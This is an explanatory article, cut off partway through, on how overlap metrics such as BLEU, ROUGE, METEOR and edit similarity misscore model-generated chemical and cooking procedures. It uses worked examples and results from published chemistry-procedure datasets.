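# Why word-overlap metrics misjudge generated procedures

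## What generated procedures are and how word overlap scores them

A generated procedure is step-by-step instructions that a language model writes for a practical task, such as making a compound, running a laboratory protocol or cooking a dish. The model receives a chemical reaction, an experimental goal or the name of a dish, and its instructions usually include substances, temperatures and times. Researchers compare the instructions with a reference procedure that a human recorded for the same task, and rarely carry them out to see whether they work. The comparison often uses an overlap metric, a score computed from the words or characters that the two texts share.

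Overlap metrics are known to misjudge procedures. They lower the score when two people describe the same step in different words, but lower it very little when one changed word ruins the result. *A Scientific Reasoning Model for Organic Synthesis Procedure Generation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both faults with examples from chemistry. A string comparison counts NEt3 as a mismatch for triethylamine, although they are the same substance, and barely lowers the score when sodium hydroxide replaces sodium hydride, although they are very different substances.

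Researchers disagree about how to score generated procedures. Some would keep the overlap metrics, which take little compute and give repeatable results, while others prefer to break procedures into steps and compare those by fixed rules. A third group uses a model judge, a language model that grades a procedure, usually against a rubric that lists the criteria and the points for each. Others would rely on experienced chemists and laboratory results.

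### From prose to action sequences

In chemistry, models usually generate a procedure from a reaction equation. In *Inferring experimental procedures from text-based representations of chemical reactions*, Vaucher, Schwaller and colleagues (2021) at IBM Research Europe trained models to generate the steps for carrying out a reaction from its equation. The equations were in SMILES, a notation that represents molecules as strings of characters. They took 693,517 reactions with their procedures from a commercial database of patents. In *ReactXT*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2024) released OpenExp, an open dataset for the same task with 274,439 pairs of reactions and procedures. Liu and colleagues at Microsoft Research assembled 905,990 pairs for their model QFANG.

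The models in these papers write action sequences rather than ordinary prose. An action sequence is a procedure written as a list of standard operations, each with its substances and conditions. Vaucher, Zipoli and colleagues designed the format that much of the later work adopted or extended in *Automated extraction of chemical synthesis actions from experimental procedures* (2020). The format has about two dozen laboratory operations, among them Add, Stir, Filter and Wash, and each operation accepts only certain properties. Stir, for instance, can have only a duration, a temperature and an atmosphere. A typical patent procedure of four long sentences becomes sixteen actions.

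A recipe for white sauce, rewritten in the same style, looks like this:

| Free text | Action sequence |
|---|---|
| Melt 30 g of butter in a small pan over low heat. | ADD butter (30 g); SETTEMPERATURE low heat |
| Stir in 30 g of flour and cook for 2 minutes. | ADD flour (30 g); STIR for 2 min |
| Pour in 500 ml of warm milk and simmer, stirring, for about 5 minutes, until the sauce thickens. | ADD warm milk (500 ml); STIR for 5 min at a simmer |
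| Season with salt. | ADD salt; YIELD white sauce |

Melting, stirring in, pouring in and seasoning have all become ADD. This is deliberate, as Vaucher and colleagues list "combine", "dissolve", "pour" and "treat" among the many verbs that their Add covers. The small pan is gone because they leave out glassware and apparatus, which they say depend on the scale of the work and the equipment available. "Until the sauce thickens", probably the most useful phrase in the recipe for a cook, is also gone because the format cannot represent an operation that depends on the state of the mixture.

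An action sequence therefore removes much of the harmless variation in wording before scoring, but not all of it. For example, a chemist who stops a reaction by adding water can record the step as a Quench or an Add, and a Partition is equivalent to two Adds followed by a PhaseSeparation.

In their 2021 work, Vaucher and colleagues simplified the text further. They replaced the names of most substances with numbered placeholders that refer to the molecules in the equation. They sorted temperatures and durations into ranges, so that anything between 3 and 10 hours counts as the same duration and anything between 10 and 40 °C as the same temperature. They also dropped quantities, because patents report them too unevenly across different scales of production. A model scored on their data therefore cannot lose points for a wrong amount. QFANG's procedures keep the amounts and read almost like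 sentences. BLEU scores from the two papers thus describe different kinds of text, and comparing them is not very informative.

### The formulas, worked on one recipe step

Most overlap metrics count n-grams. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, so "chopped onion" is a 2-gram and "cook for 10 minutes" is a 4-gram. Take one step from a reference recipe and a harmless paraphrase of it, in lower case and without punctuation:

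- Reference: *add the chopped onion and cook for 10 minutes*
- Generated: *tip in the chopped onions and cook for 10 minutes*

The reference has 9 words and the generated step has 10. Any cook would do the same thing on reading either.

**BLEU** measures precision, the share of the generated text's n-grams that also occur in the reference. For each length n,

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\big(\text{count}_{\text{gen}}(g),\ \text{count}_{\text{ref}}(g)\big)}{\sum_{g} \text{count}_{\text{gen}}(g)}$$

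where g runs over the different n-grams in the generated text. The minimum in the numerator is the "clipping". Without it, a model could write "salt salt salt" against the reference "add salt" and collect three matches out of three. With it, the reference's single "salt" allows only one.

BLEU-4 then takes the geometric mean of the precisions for n from 1 to 4 and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

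$$\text{BLEU-4} = BP \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \ge r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c < r \end{cases}$$

Here c is the length of the generated text and r is the length of the reference. The penalty is needed because precision alone rewards a model for stopping early. "Add the chopped onion" has perfect precision against the reference step, but it has only 4 words to the reference's 9, so the penalty reduces its score to 0.29.

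In the paraphrase, 7 of the 10 single words match the reference, as do 5 of the 9 word pairs, 3 of the 8 triples and 2 of the 7 four-word runs. The generated step is longer than the reference, so there is no brevity penalty. The product of the four fractions is 1/24, and its fourth root is 0.452. Papers usually report this score multiplied by 100, as 45.2.

Because BLEU uses a geometric mean, the whole score is zero if any of the four precisions is zero. Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, objected that this can make BLEU meaningless for single sentences. Had the model written "ten minutes" instead of "10 minutes", no four-word run would have matched and the step would have scored 0. BLEU's designers meant it for whole test sets, where researchers pool the counts before computing the precisions and zeros rarely occur. The problem recurs with short action sequences, some of which have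 fewer than four words, and Vaucher and colleagues (2020) adapted the calculation to avoid penalising them.

**ROUGE** starts from the reference. ROUGE-N measures recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that turn up in the generated text. With one reference, the formula that Mussabayev (2024), in *WRDScore*, restates from the original work reduces to

$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\text{matching } n\text{-grams}}{n\text{-grams in the reference}}$$

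For the onion step this gives 7/9, or 0.778, for single words and 5/8, or 0.625, for pairs. ROUGE-L uses no fixed n. It looks for the longest common subsequence (LCS), meaning the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here that series is "the chopped and cook for 10 minutes", seven words long. Dividing its length by the number of words in each text gives a recall R and a precision P, which the usual version combines with equal weight:

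$$R = \frac{LCS}{r} = \frac{7}{9}, \qquad P = \frac{LCS}{c} = \frac{7}{10}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{14}{19} \approx 0.737$$

Common software computes a combined score like this for ROUGE-N as well, so a published "ROUGE-1" may be either recall or the combination.

**METEOR** is the only one of these metrics that gives credit for synonyms. It pairs the words of the two texts one to one, in stages. First it pairs identical words, then words with the same stem, and then words that WordNet, a dictionary of general English, lists as synonyms. Each stage works only on the words that earlier stages left over. (Later metrics such as BERTScore replace the dictionary with learned word vectors.) From the pairs Banerjee and Lavie compute a precision P and a recall R, with most of the weight on recall, and then subtract something for words that are out of order:

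$$F_{\text{mean}} = \frac{10PR}{R + 9P}, \qquad \text{penalty} = 0.5\left(\frac{\text{chunks}}{\text{matches}}\right)^3, \qquad \text{METEOR} = F_{\text{mean}}\,(1 - \text{penalty})$$

A chunk is a run of matched words that are adjacent in both texts. If the two texts contain the same words but in thoroughly scrambled order, each matched word is its own chunk and the score falls by half.

In the paraphrase, the stemming stage pairs "onions" with "onion", which brings the matches to eight. The dictionary does not list "tip" and "add" as synonyms, so they stay unpaired. P is therefore 8/10 and R is 8/9. The eight pairs form a single chunk, so the penalty is about 0.001. The score is 0.878.

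**Edit similarity** ignores words and works on characters. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other, and

$$\text{edit similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{Levenshtein distance}}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

Turning the reference into the paraphrase takes seven edits. Three replace the letters of "add" with "tip", three insert a space and "in", and one adds an "s" to "onion". The paraphrase is the longer text at 49 characters, including spaces, so the similarity is 1 − 7/49, or 0.857.

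| Score for the same paraphrase | Calculation | Result (× 100) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | (7/10 × 5/9 × 3/8 × 2/7)^(1/4) | 45.2 |
| ROUGE-1 (recall) | 7/9 | 77.8 |
| ROUGE-2 (recall) | 5/8 | 62.5 |
| ROUGE-L | 14/19 | 73.7 |
| METEOR | 0.879 × (1 − 0.001) | 87.8 |
| Edit similarity | 1 − 7/49 | 85.7 |
| Exact match | texts differ | 0 |

The cooking action is the same, but the scores range from 0 to nearly 88. BLEU-4 is the strictest of the graded scores because each word belongs to up to four different four-word runs. The plural s in "onions" alone eliminates three of the five four-word matches the step would otherwise have had.

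### Reading a threshold

Papers on chemical procedures usually also report columns with names like "75%LEV" or "LEV 75%" alongside the average edit similarity. These give the percentage of generated procedures whose edit similarity to their reference is at least 75%. The onion paraphrase would count towards a 75% column but not a 90% one. A 100% column shows exact match, the percentage of generated procedures identical to their references.

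Liu and colleagues report a LEV 75% score of 4.3 for QFANG's best version, meaning that 4.3% of its procedures pass the 75% mark for edit similarity. A reader who mistook this score for an average similarity would greatly underrate the model. Its average edit similarity is 57.4%, and 78.8% of its procedures pass the 50% mark.

Where the threshold sits can decide which model wins. Vaucher and colleagues compared a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, with a much simpler "nearest neighbour" method that finds the most similar known reaction and adapts its procedure:

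| Share of procedures reaching | Nearest neighbour | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% similarity | 6.65% | 3.60% |
| 90% | 12.50% | 10.10% |
| 75% | 20.30% | 24.74% |
| 50% | 55.46% | 68.73% |

Adapting an old procedure gives more near-perfect copies, while the transformer gives more rough matches. These results don't show which method a chemist should prefer.

Even procedures chosen at random can get fairly high overlap scores. Vaucher and colleagues picked procedures at random from the training data, regardless of the reaction, as a baseline. These scored a BLEU of 35.1, compared with 54.7 for the transformer, and 24% of them reached 50% edit similarity. Most chemical procedures involve adding substances, stirring and concentrating, so a model earns a fair number of points just for producing text that resembles a procedure. Much of the information in an overlap score on this task is therefore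 in its distance from the random baseline, and scores are hard to interpret when a paper omits that baseline.

### One reference, one right answer

Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU in 2002 to score machine translation, and Lin introduced ROUGE in 2004 to score summaries. METEOR followed in 2005 as an attempt to improve on BLEU for translation. Researchers working on chemical procedures adopted BLEU around 2020 and 2021 and added the other two later.

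In 2020, Vaucher and colleagues used BLEU and edit similarity to score an extraction model, which converted sentences from patents into actions. Overlap with a hand-made answer is a reasonable test of extraction because the sentence largely determines the answer, though even there they found that many of the "wrong" outputs were acceptable alternatives. A year later, the IBM group used the same scores for prediction, where the model is given only the reaction equation and no text determines the answer. Liu and colleagues followed the IBM group in using these scores for OpenExp and added ROUGE, and the QFANG team also reported METEOR.

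In prediction, all of these scores depend on the assumption that the reference is the only right answer. Vaucher and colleagues called this "a weak assumption", since the same product can often be made in several ways and the same way can be written down in several forms. They warned that their scheme penalises sequences that are "chemically equivalent but linguistically different". They kept it because they knew of no more reliable way to compare models statistically, which is understandable with a test set of 69,352 reactions.

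Translation researchers had some protection against this problem because they could use several references. Banerjee and Lavie tested METEOR on data with four human translations of every sentence, and METEOR scores a text against each reference and keeps the best result. A generated procedure normally gets a single reference, partly because of how researchers clean their data. Vaucher and colleagues found 326,929 reactions that occurred more than once in the patent records. For 47,299 of them, the recorded action sequences differed, sometimes only in how they described an operation, and sometimes in temperature, duration or the order of addition, with equal success reported. The researchers kept one randomly chosen record per reaction and discarded the rest. The kept record became the reference, so a model that produced a different, discarded version would lose points for it.

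The reference can also be faulty. In all three datasets, a model extracted the reference action sequences from prose and made errors. Two chemistry graduate students checked 250 OpenExp sequences against the original descriptions and found that only 126 had at most one error, according to Liu and colleagues. The patents themselves also contain defects, such as quantities that do not balance and missing purification steps. In the 2021 study, a trained chemist assessed the reference and generated procedures for 500 reactions without knowing which was which, and judged 201 of the references inadequate. For 19 of the 500 reactions, the generated procedure was identical to the reference and so had a perfect score on every string comparison, but the chemist rejected three of these.

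## Why equivalent wording loses points and dangerous substitutions barely do

Liu and colleagues give no numbers for their two examples, NaOH (sodium hydroxide) in place of NaH (sodium hydride) and NEt3 in place of triethylamine. The drop in edit similarity and BLEU from each substitution is easy to calculate by hand.

### Characters

Inserting one letter turns NaH into NaOH. The longer name has four characters, so the edit similarity is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. Turning triethylamine into NEt3 takes 12 edits, because only a single "t" survives. The longer name has 13 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 12/13, or about 0.08. The metric therefore scores the wrong base nearly ten times as high as an abbreviation for the same amine.

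The result is even worse if the reference has "NaH" and the model writes "sodium hydride", the full name of the same substance. The two strings share no characters, since the comparison is case-sensitive, so their similarity is 0.

| Reference | Same thing, written differently | Edit similarity | Different thing | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaH | sodium hydride | 0.00 | NaOH | 0.75 |
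| triethylamine | NEt3 | 0.08 | triethanolamine | 0.80 |
| 573 K | 300 °C | 0.17 | 973 K | 0.80 |
| baking soda | bicarbonate of soda | 0.42 | baking powder | 0.69 |

Chemists give related compounds related names, so two different substances often differ by a few letters, while an abbreviation may share almost nothing with the full name. Similarly, one wrong digit counts as one edit whether it raises a temperature by 1 degree or 400.

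Spelling has so little to do with what a substance does that edit similarity scores substitutions well or badly more or less by luck. Sugar in place of salt, for example, has a similarity of only 0.20, which is about what a cook would want.

Edit distance also ignores the direction of a substitution, which can change the consequences. Confusing NaH with NaOH counts as one edit either way. If a model writes NaOH where the reference has NaH, the base is milder and the reaction will most likely fail. If it writes NaH where the reference has NaOH dissolved in water, the procedure now combines NaH with water, and the two react violently and give off hydrogen.

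### Words

Metrics that count words ignore spelling, so they avoid this particular problem and run into another. Take a step of twelve words from a cake recipe:

*sift the flour with 5 g of baking soda and some salt*

One model writes "grams" for "g". Another writes "powder" for "soda", and since baking powder has only a fraction of the raising power of baking soda, its cake comes out flat. In both cases the changed word breaks one of the 12 single words, 2 of the 11 pairs, 3 of the 10 triples and 4 of the 9 four-word runs:

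$$\text{BLEU-4} = \left(\frac{11}{12}\cdot\frac{9}{11}\cdot\frac{7}{10}\cdot\frac{5}{9}\right)^{1/4} = \left(\frac{7}{24}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.73$$

ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L are 11/12, or 0.92, for both models. Edit similarity is also the same for both, at 0.93, because each change happens to take four edits. The ROUGE scores would be the same for any step of this length in which one word replaces another, including NaOH for NaH and NEt3 for triethylamine.

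The position of a changed word affects the BLEU score more than the word's meaning does. If the model had changed the first word of the step instead, it would have broken only one run of each length, and the score would have been 0.90.

Real paraphrases usually change several words at once, and then word-based metrics can rank a good step below a bad one. Suvarna, Manica and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning large language models to generate single-atom catalyst synthesis procedures*, trained a model to write procedures for catalysts in which single metal atoms sit on a solid support. They give "Chloroplatinic acid was dissolved in DI water" and "Add H2PtCl6 to water" as two descriptions of one step (DI means deionised). They also warn that ethanol is the wrong solvent for this compound when the aim is single platinum atoms, because the platinum can react too early and clump together. With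 the first sentence as the reference, the scores come out like this:

| Generated step | BLEU-4 (× 100) | ROUGE-1 recall (× 100) | ROUGE-L (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| add H2PtCl6 to water | 0 | 14.3 | 18.2 |
| chloroplatinic acid was dissolved in ethanol | 64.3 | 71.4 | 76.9 |

The correct step shares only the word "water" with the reference. The step that spoils the catalyst copies five of the reference's seven words.

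### Length

Researchers usually score whole procedures, and a longer text makes a single error cheaper. In a procedure of 120 words, one changed word still breaks one single word, two pairs, three triples and four four-word runs, but now out of 120, 119, 118 and 117. BLEU-4 comes to about 0.98. A few other changes to the same procedure are worth comparing, on the assumption that no run of words occurs twice:

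| Change to a 120-word procedure | BLEU-4 (× 100) |
|---|---|
| One word replaced, whether by an equivalent or by the wrong substance | 97.9 |
| Two neighbouring six-word steps in reverse order | 96.1 |
| One six-word step left out | 93.6 |
| Ten words replaced by equivalents, spread through the text | 78.2 |

A working procedure written in different notation loses about 22 points, while a near-copy with one fatal substitution loses 2. Harmless differences tend to occur many times in a text, but one serious mistake is enough to ruin the result. A score that averages over all the words therefore mostly reflects the harmless differences. Suvarna and colleagues similarly note that text-overlap scores can stay fairly high when key steps are missing, duplicated or in the wrong place.

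These figures assume that the model gets everything else right. A model that picks the wrong base might well pick a different solvent and temperature too, which would lower its score further. But the extra loss would come from those other words, and an equally large set of harmless changes would lower the score as much.

Edit similarity also weights each substance by the length of its name. In a sample procedure from Liu and colleagues, the starting material is a SMILES string of more than 60 characters, which QFANG can copy from the equation it receives. The reagent, which QFANG has to choose, is manganese dioxide, which has 17 characters. Copying the string correctly would therefore add more to the score than choosing the right reagent.

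Length has the opposite effect on exact match. Treating actions as independent, Vaucher and colleagues estimated that their transformer would get a single action exactly right 72.7% of the time. At that rate, a sequence of ten actions would match its reference completely only about 4% of the time. Exact match gives a long procedure with a fatal substitution a zero, but it gives the same score to one that only has "grams" in place of "g".

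### The kinds of harmless difference

**Names and formulas.** Vaucher and colleagues note that "isopropanol", "2-propanol" and "propan-2-ol" are the same substance, but the edit similarity of "isopropanol" and "propan-2-ol" is 0.45. *Can Agents Price a Reaction?* (2026), which tests whether models can work out what a reaction's chemicals cost, describes how one procedure often mixes abbreviations, common names, systematic names and formulas. Scanning errors add more variants, such as CH3l for CH3I, where most readers wouldn't notice that a lower-case L has replaced the I.

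Word-overlap metrics can also miss a real difference between chemicals. *Can Agents Price a Reaction?* notes that TEA can stand for triethylamine or triethanolamine. If the reference means one and the generated procedure means the other, the two texts are identical and the step gets full marks. Converting names to a standard form before scoring removes many of the false mismatches, but an ambiguous abbreviation can still be converted to the wrong molecule.

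**Quantities and units.** A chemist can give the amount of a catalyst as 5 mol% or 0.05 equivalents, and the amount of a liquid by volume or mass. Some conversions need only arithmetic, but others need a fact from outside the text, as when a recipe calls for a stick of butter and the model writes 113 g. Phrases such as "excess" or "a few drops" have no exact numerical equivalent, so no one can say definitively whether a number agrees with them.

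Patents often give the time a mixture stood or stirred as "overnight". Vaucher and colleagues note that the word has little quantitative meaning and only indicates that nobody was watching the reaction outside working hours. If the reference is "stir for 16 h", then "stir overnight" scores 0.43 on edit similarity and "stir for 1 h" scores 0.92.

For their dataset they wrote rules to turn such phrases into numbers, covering "overnight", "over the weekend", "RT" for room temperature, numbers written as words and several ways of writing degrees. The rules still failed often enough that they had to discard 127,598 of about 3.5 million records because of durations and 37,485 because of temperatures. An overlap metric has no rules for converting these phrases to numbers.

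"QUENCH with water" and "ADD water" can record the same step, but their edit similarity is only 0.35. "FILTER keep precipitate" and "FILTER keep filtrate" have a similarity of 0.70, although a chemist who keeps the wrong one throws away the product. Procedures often leave out which part to keep, and the IBM group had to infer it from the neighbouring steps for the 2021 dataset.

Datasets also label the same operation differently. In *ChemActor*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found SETTEMP in one collection of action sequences where another had SETTEMPERATURE. Those labels have a similarity of 0.50, lower than the 0.64 between DRYSOLUTION and DRYSOLID, which are different operations within a single dataset. Zhang and colleagues concluded that metrics based on character edits can't capture the meaning of synthesis actions, and added measures of their own.

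Dividing the same procedure into different steps can lower a model's score even after a program has converted the text into actions. Suvarna and colleagues describe a reference in which dissolving a substance in ethanol and stirring for 12 hours appear in separate sentences. A model that puts both into one sentence can lose credit for a "missing" step. Liu and colleagues used a similarly strict reward to train QFANG. To keep the checking simple, it treats a synonymous action as wrong.

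The order of addition makes no difference for salt and pepper in a soup, but it matters in a custard, where pouring the eggs into the hot milk scrambles them. If the reference step is "Pour the hot milk into the eggs" and the generated step is "Pour the eggs into the hot milk", the two contain exactly the same words, so the generated step gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score and a METEOR score of 0.91. Its BLEU-4 score is 0 if the step stands alone, since no four-word run matches, but in a long procedure such a reversal lowers BLEU-4 by only a few points.

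Scoring should therefore take order into account. *OSPAR*, a paper on extracting organic syntheses from text, describes the order of addition as information chemists usually need to reproduce a reaction reliably. An evaluator has to know which reorderings are safe for the particular reaction, and can't learn this from the words alone.

### How often procedures differ

The duplicate patent records give some idea of how much procedures for one reaction vary. Vaucher and colleagues found 326,929 reactions more than once, and 47,299 of these (14.5%) had differing action sequences.

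That share probably understates the variation a metric has to handle. The group simplified the sequences before comparing them, which removed differences such as "overnight" versus "16 h". Companies also reuse text between patents, so some of the matching records may be copies rather than independent descriptions. However, not every difference among the 47,299 is harmless. The IBM group couldn't rule out that some records were inaccurate, misleading or false.

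They also sorted the differences between their transformer's predictions and the references across the whole test set. Grouped into broader classes, their counts are:

| How the prediction differs from the reference | Procedures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | 2,498 | 3.6% |
| Same actions in a different order | 620 | 0.9% |
| Same actions with different details, such as time or temperature | 3,717 | 5.4% |
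| One action replaced by another | 3,720 | 5.4% |
| One action present on only one side | 5,726 | 8.3% |
| Several actions present on only one side | 13,064 | 18.8% |
| A mixture of these | 40,007 | 57.7% |

Some of these differences look minor. More than half the cases where only the details differ involve only the properties of a single Stir action. In 395 of the replacements, one side has Add and the other has MakeSolution, which can be two ways of recording the same work. For one reaction that the group prints in full, the transformer's output differed from the reference only by an extra period of stirring before a reagent was added.

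Others are harder to judge. In 432 cases the model swapped Stir and Reflux, and the IBM group suggest that swaps between such similar actions may mean the exact choice matters little. That may often be true, but refluxing means boiling, and a reaction that needs to boil may not work if someone only stirs it. When exactly one action had no counterpart, it was most often a purification (1,033 cases) or a wash (891). If the model left out a purification that the patent included, the step may have been necessary, or it may have been one the chemist could have skipped.

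When several actions were missing from one text, that text was the prediction about four times as often as the reference (10,502 cases against 2,562). So the transformer tended to leave out steps, and at least some of its lost points were presumably deserved.

The counts record the form of each difference but not whether it matters in the laboratory. More than half of the procedures fall into the mixed class, which the table does not break down further. These data therefore cannot separate the score lost to equivalent wording from the score lost to real mistakes. An overlap score cannot separate them either, because it combines both kinds of difference into one number.

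### Why METEOR's synonyms don't solve the problem

METEOR gives credit for synonyms, and in the cake recipe this puts the two steps in the right order. Its dictionary, WordNet, lists "g" as a synonym of "gram", so the step with "grams" scores almost exactly 1, while the step with "powder" scores 0.91. The gap is small for a substitution that ruins the cake.

METEOR's synonym matching works much less well in chemistry. WordNet has no entry for NEt3. It does list baking soda and bicarbonate of soda as synonyms, but METEOR can't use this because it matches single words with single words. Krishna's *Source code for nltk.translate.meteor_score*, the METEOR program in a widely used Python toolkit, discards every synonym of more than one word. Many chemicals have names like "sodium hydroxide" or "acetic acid", so this excludes a large part of the vocabulary a chemist would want to match.

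The dictionary can also give credit for wrong words. Krishna's program accepts a synonym in any sense of a word, and one sense of "oil" in WordNet is petroleum. If the reference recipe has "fry the onions in oil", a generated recipe with "petroleum" instead would get full credit for the word. By default, the program also converts both texts to lower case, which makes CO (carbon monoxide) and Co (cobalt) the same word.

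Some published METEOR scores give no credit for synonyms. *Reasoning or Just Prompting?* (2026), a study of how language models reason about chemistry, computed METEOR without WordNet synonyms, matching only identical words and words with the same stem.

If METEOR used a complete dictionary of chemical names instead of WordNet, NEt3 would match triethylamine, but writing NaOH in place of NaH would still count the same as any other one-word mismatch. A twelve-word step with that error in the middle would score 0.91, and a 120-word procedure with the same error would score 0.99.

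## The case for keeping overlap metrics

Most researchers who keep overlap metrics know about these faults. They use the scores to compare models and seldom to judge a single procedure. A group that has trained three models needs to know which does best across a whole test set. A score for that purpose should be easy to compute, give the same result on every run and let other groups compare their own models later.

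### Cost, repeatability and comparison across papers

BLEU is much faster than a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) timed two BLEU programs and two reward models. The faster BLEU program took 0.8 milliseconds per text, and the larger reward model, with 27 billion parameters, took 73 milliseconds. At those speeds, scoring the 69,352 test reactions of Vaucher and colleagues would take about a minute with BLEU and nearly an hour and a half with the reward model.

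BLEU also gives the same score every time for the same two texts, whereas language models that grade text are less dependable. *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (Alam, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes these models' judgments as costly and highly sensitive to the prompt, the language and how researchers combine scores, which makes results hard to reproduce. It proposes small trained models that give fixed scores, so it supports fixed scoring in general more than BLEU in particular.

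Shared metrics let researchers compare new models with old ones without asking a chemist to grade everything again. Zhang and colleagues' ChemActor paper compares five earlier models, whose BLEU-4 scores on OpenExp range from 39.5 to 44.0. This comparison was possible because OpenExp, which Liu and colleagues built following IBM's preprocessing steps, is open to everyone, while IBM's own data is not.

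Comparisons of overlap scores are much less reliable when papers use different data or software. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models, cites Post's finding that published BLEU scores are not comparable across papers. Scoring programs differ in how they split text into tokens, whether they ignore capitalization and what they do when no n-gram of some length matches. Overlap metrics therefore help with comparison mainly when groups share a test set and a scoring program.

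### A high floor and a changing winner

In 2021, Vaucher and colleagues called overlap metrics "the most reliable scheme" for a statistically meaningful comparison of models. They conceded that their scores penalise equivalent sequences and warned readers to take "extreme care" with the results.

The size of the test set explains much of their confidence. If a share p of n procedures passes some mark, the standard error of that share is

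$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In their study, 68.73% of the transformer's procedures reached 50% edit similarity, against 66.04% for BART, another neural network. With 69,352 reactions, the standard error of each percentage is about 0.18 points, so the 2.7-point gap is far too large to be chance. If a chemist had graded 500 procedures from each model instead, the standard error would have been around 2 points, and the same gap could easily have been chance.

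Their results for all five methods, including two random baselines, were:

| Method | Valid sequences | BLEU | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random procedure from any training reaction | 61.6% | 35.1 | 0.00% |
| Random procedure from a reaction with the same number of molecules | 100.0% | 38.5 | 0.01% |
| Nearest neighbour | 99.6% | 53.2 | 6.65% |
| BART | 99.6% | 54.5 | 0.98% |
| Transformer | 99.7% | 54.7 | 3.60% |

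A sequence is valid if a program can read it back as actions and it mentions every molecule in the equation. A procedure for the wrong reaction but with the right number of molecules gets a BLEU score of 38.5, about 70% of the transformer's score. The transformer scores 16.2 points above that baseline, compared with 14.7 for the much simpler nearest-neighbour method.

The best method depends on the metric as well as on the similarity threshold. Of the three real methods, the transformer has the highest BLEU score and the nearest neighbour the lowest, but the nearest neighbour gets more exact matches than the transformer. BART is only 0.2 BLEU points behind the transformer but gets about a quarter as many exact matches. Vaucher and colleagues continued with the transformer for a reason that didn't come from the table. They argued that neural networks are more general than a search for similar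 reactions because they take into account features such as the functional groups in a reaction.

Rankings also change with the metric in the QFANG results of Liu and colleagues at Microsoft:

| Method | BLEU-4 | METEOR | At least 90% edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 39.1 | 50.0 | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o, shown one similar procedure | 29.9 | 55.1 | 0.0% |
| GPT-5, shown one similar procedure | 56.4 | 64.7 | 0.8% |
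| GPT-5, shown three similar procedures | 54.4 | 66.9 | 0.6% |
| QFANG, best version | 61.3 | 69.7 | 0.3% |

QFANG leads clearly on BLEU-4 and METEOR, and it leads or ties for the lead on every other measure in the comparison except the 90% column. Large differences between models thus tend to hold across metrics, though smaller ones often don't. GPT-5, for instance, scores higher with one example on BLEU-4 but with three on METEOR.

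The results for GPT-4o point to a weakness in the statistical argument. A large sample averages out random error but not bias, so the ranking is fair only if the metrics wrongly penalize all the models about equally. That is plausible for IBM's three methods, which all draw on the same patents and write in the same format, but less so for a general-purpose model that has seen one example of the format. GPT-4o scores well below the nearest-neighbour method on BLEU-4, which measures precision, and above it on METEOR, which mostly measures recall. It probably wrote longer procedures that contained more of the reference's words along with many others. It is impossible to tell from these scores how much of its low BLEU-4 score reflects bad chemistry.

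*RECOM* (2026) reports a similar pattern outside chemistry, in answers to open-ended questions from Reddit. Overlap metrics reliably gave higher scores to answers paired with the right question than to randomly paired ones. But the five models' scores on BLEU-1, which counts single-word matches, were all between 21.09 and 22.63, and the model that came first on BLEU-1 did not come first on BLEU-4.

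### Cleaning up the text before scoring

Defenders of overlap metrics can also remove many harmless differences before computing a score. Vaucher and colleagues did this for the 2021 dataset, mainly to make the models' task easier, and the clean-up changed what the scores measure.

A program first cut each substance name down to its root, so that "saturated solution of sulfuric acid" became "sulfuric acid". It then removed spaces, converted capitals to lower case and merged characters that scanners confuse, such as the digit 1 and the letter l. Two lookup tables built from the patent database converted names to SMILES structures and structures back to the most common name. For example, "dimethyl sulfoxide" becomes CS(C)=O and then "DMSO", as does any synonym for it in the first table. Molecules from the reaction equation then became placeholders such as \$3\$.

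The researchers replaced each range of temperature, duration or pH with a short code. They also rewrote a MakeSolution at the start of a procedure as a series of Adds, which removed one way that different sequences could describe the same procedure. They deleted quantities, the number of times a chemist repeats a wash or extraction, and nearly all mentions of the atmosphere over the reaction.

After this clean-up, some differences cost nothing and others cost very little:

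| Difference between prediction and reference | Effect on edit similarity |
|---|---|
| "Isopropanol" for "propan-2-ol" | None, if the lookup table has both names |
| 4 hours for 8 hours | None, since both are in the range from 3 to 10 hours |
| 9 hours for 11 hours | A mismatch, since the range ends at 10 hours |
| Adding water recorded as Add instead of Quench | Still a mismatch |
| Ten times too much of a reagent | None, since the quantities are gone |
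| No nitrogen over a reaction that needs it | None, since the atmosphere is gone |
| About 100 °C for room temperature | One character |
| Two reagents from the equation in the wrong order | Two characters |

The clean-up deals well with names and units, which cause many of the undeserved deductions, but it does little about serious errors. Vaucher and colleagues give an eight-action example about 120 characters long. If a model's output had the mixture stirred at about 100 °C instead of room temperature, only the digit in the temperature code would change, and the edit similarity would still be 0.99.

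Placeholders have the same effect on substances. Writing \$5\$ where the reference has \$3\$ is a one-character error whichever molecules they stand for. A substitution such as NaOH for NaH is less likely in this task, but only because the equation already lists the reagents and solvents, which leaves the model to predict when to add them and what to do afterwards.

Deleting details also hides mistakes that a chemist would care about. Vaucher and colleagues acknowledge that the deletions left some sequences incomplete, especially for hydrogenations, which take place under hydrogen gas.

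The rules also fail on many records. The researchers discarded 995,674 of about 3.5 million because they could not match the molecules in the equation with those in the text. Their test set therefore contains only procedures that the rules could handle, which are probably tidier than average.

### Several good references instead of one

The most favourable recent evidence for BLEU comes from general chatbot questions. Chang and colleagues took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two models' answers and vote for the better one. They had other language models write reference answers for each prompt, scored both original answers against these with BLEU, and counted how often the user's preferred answer scored higher. They left out ties, so guessing would be right half the time.

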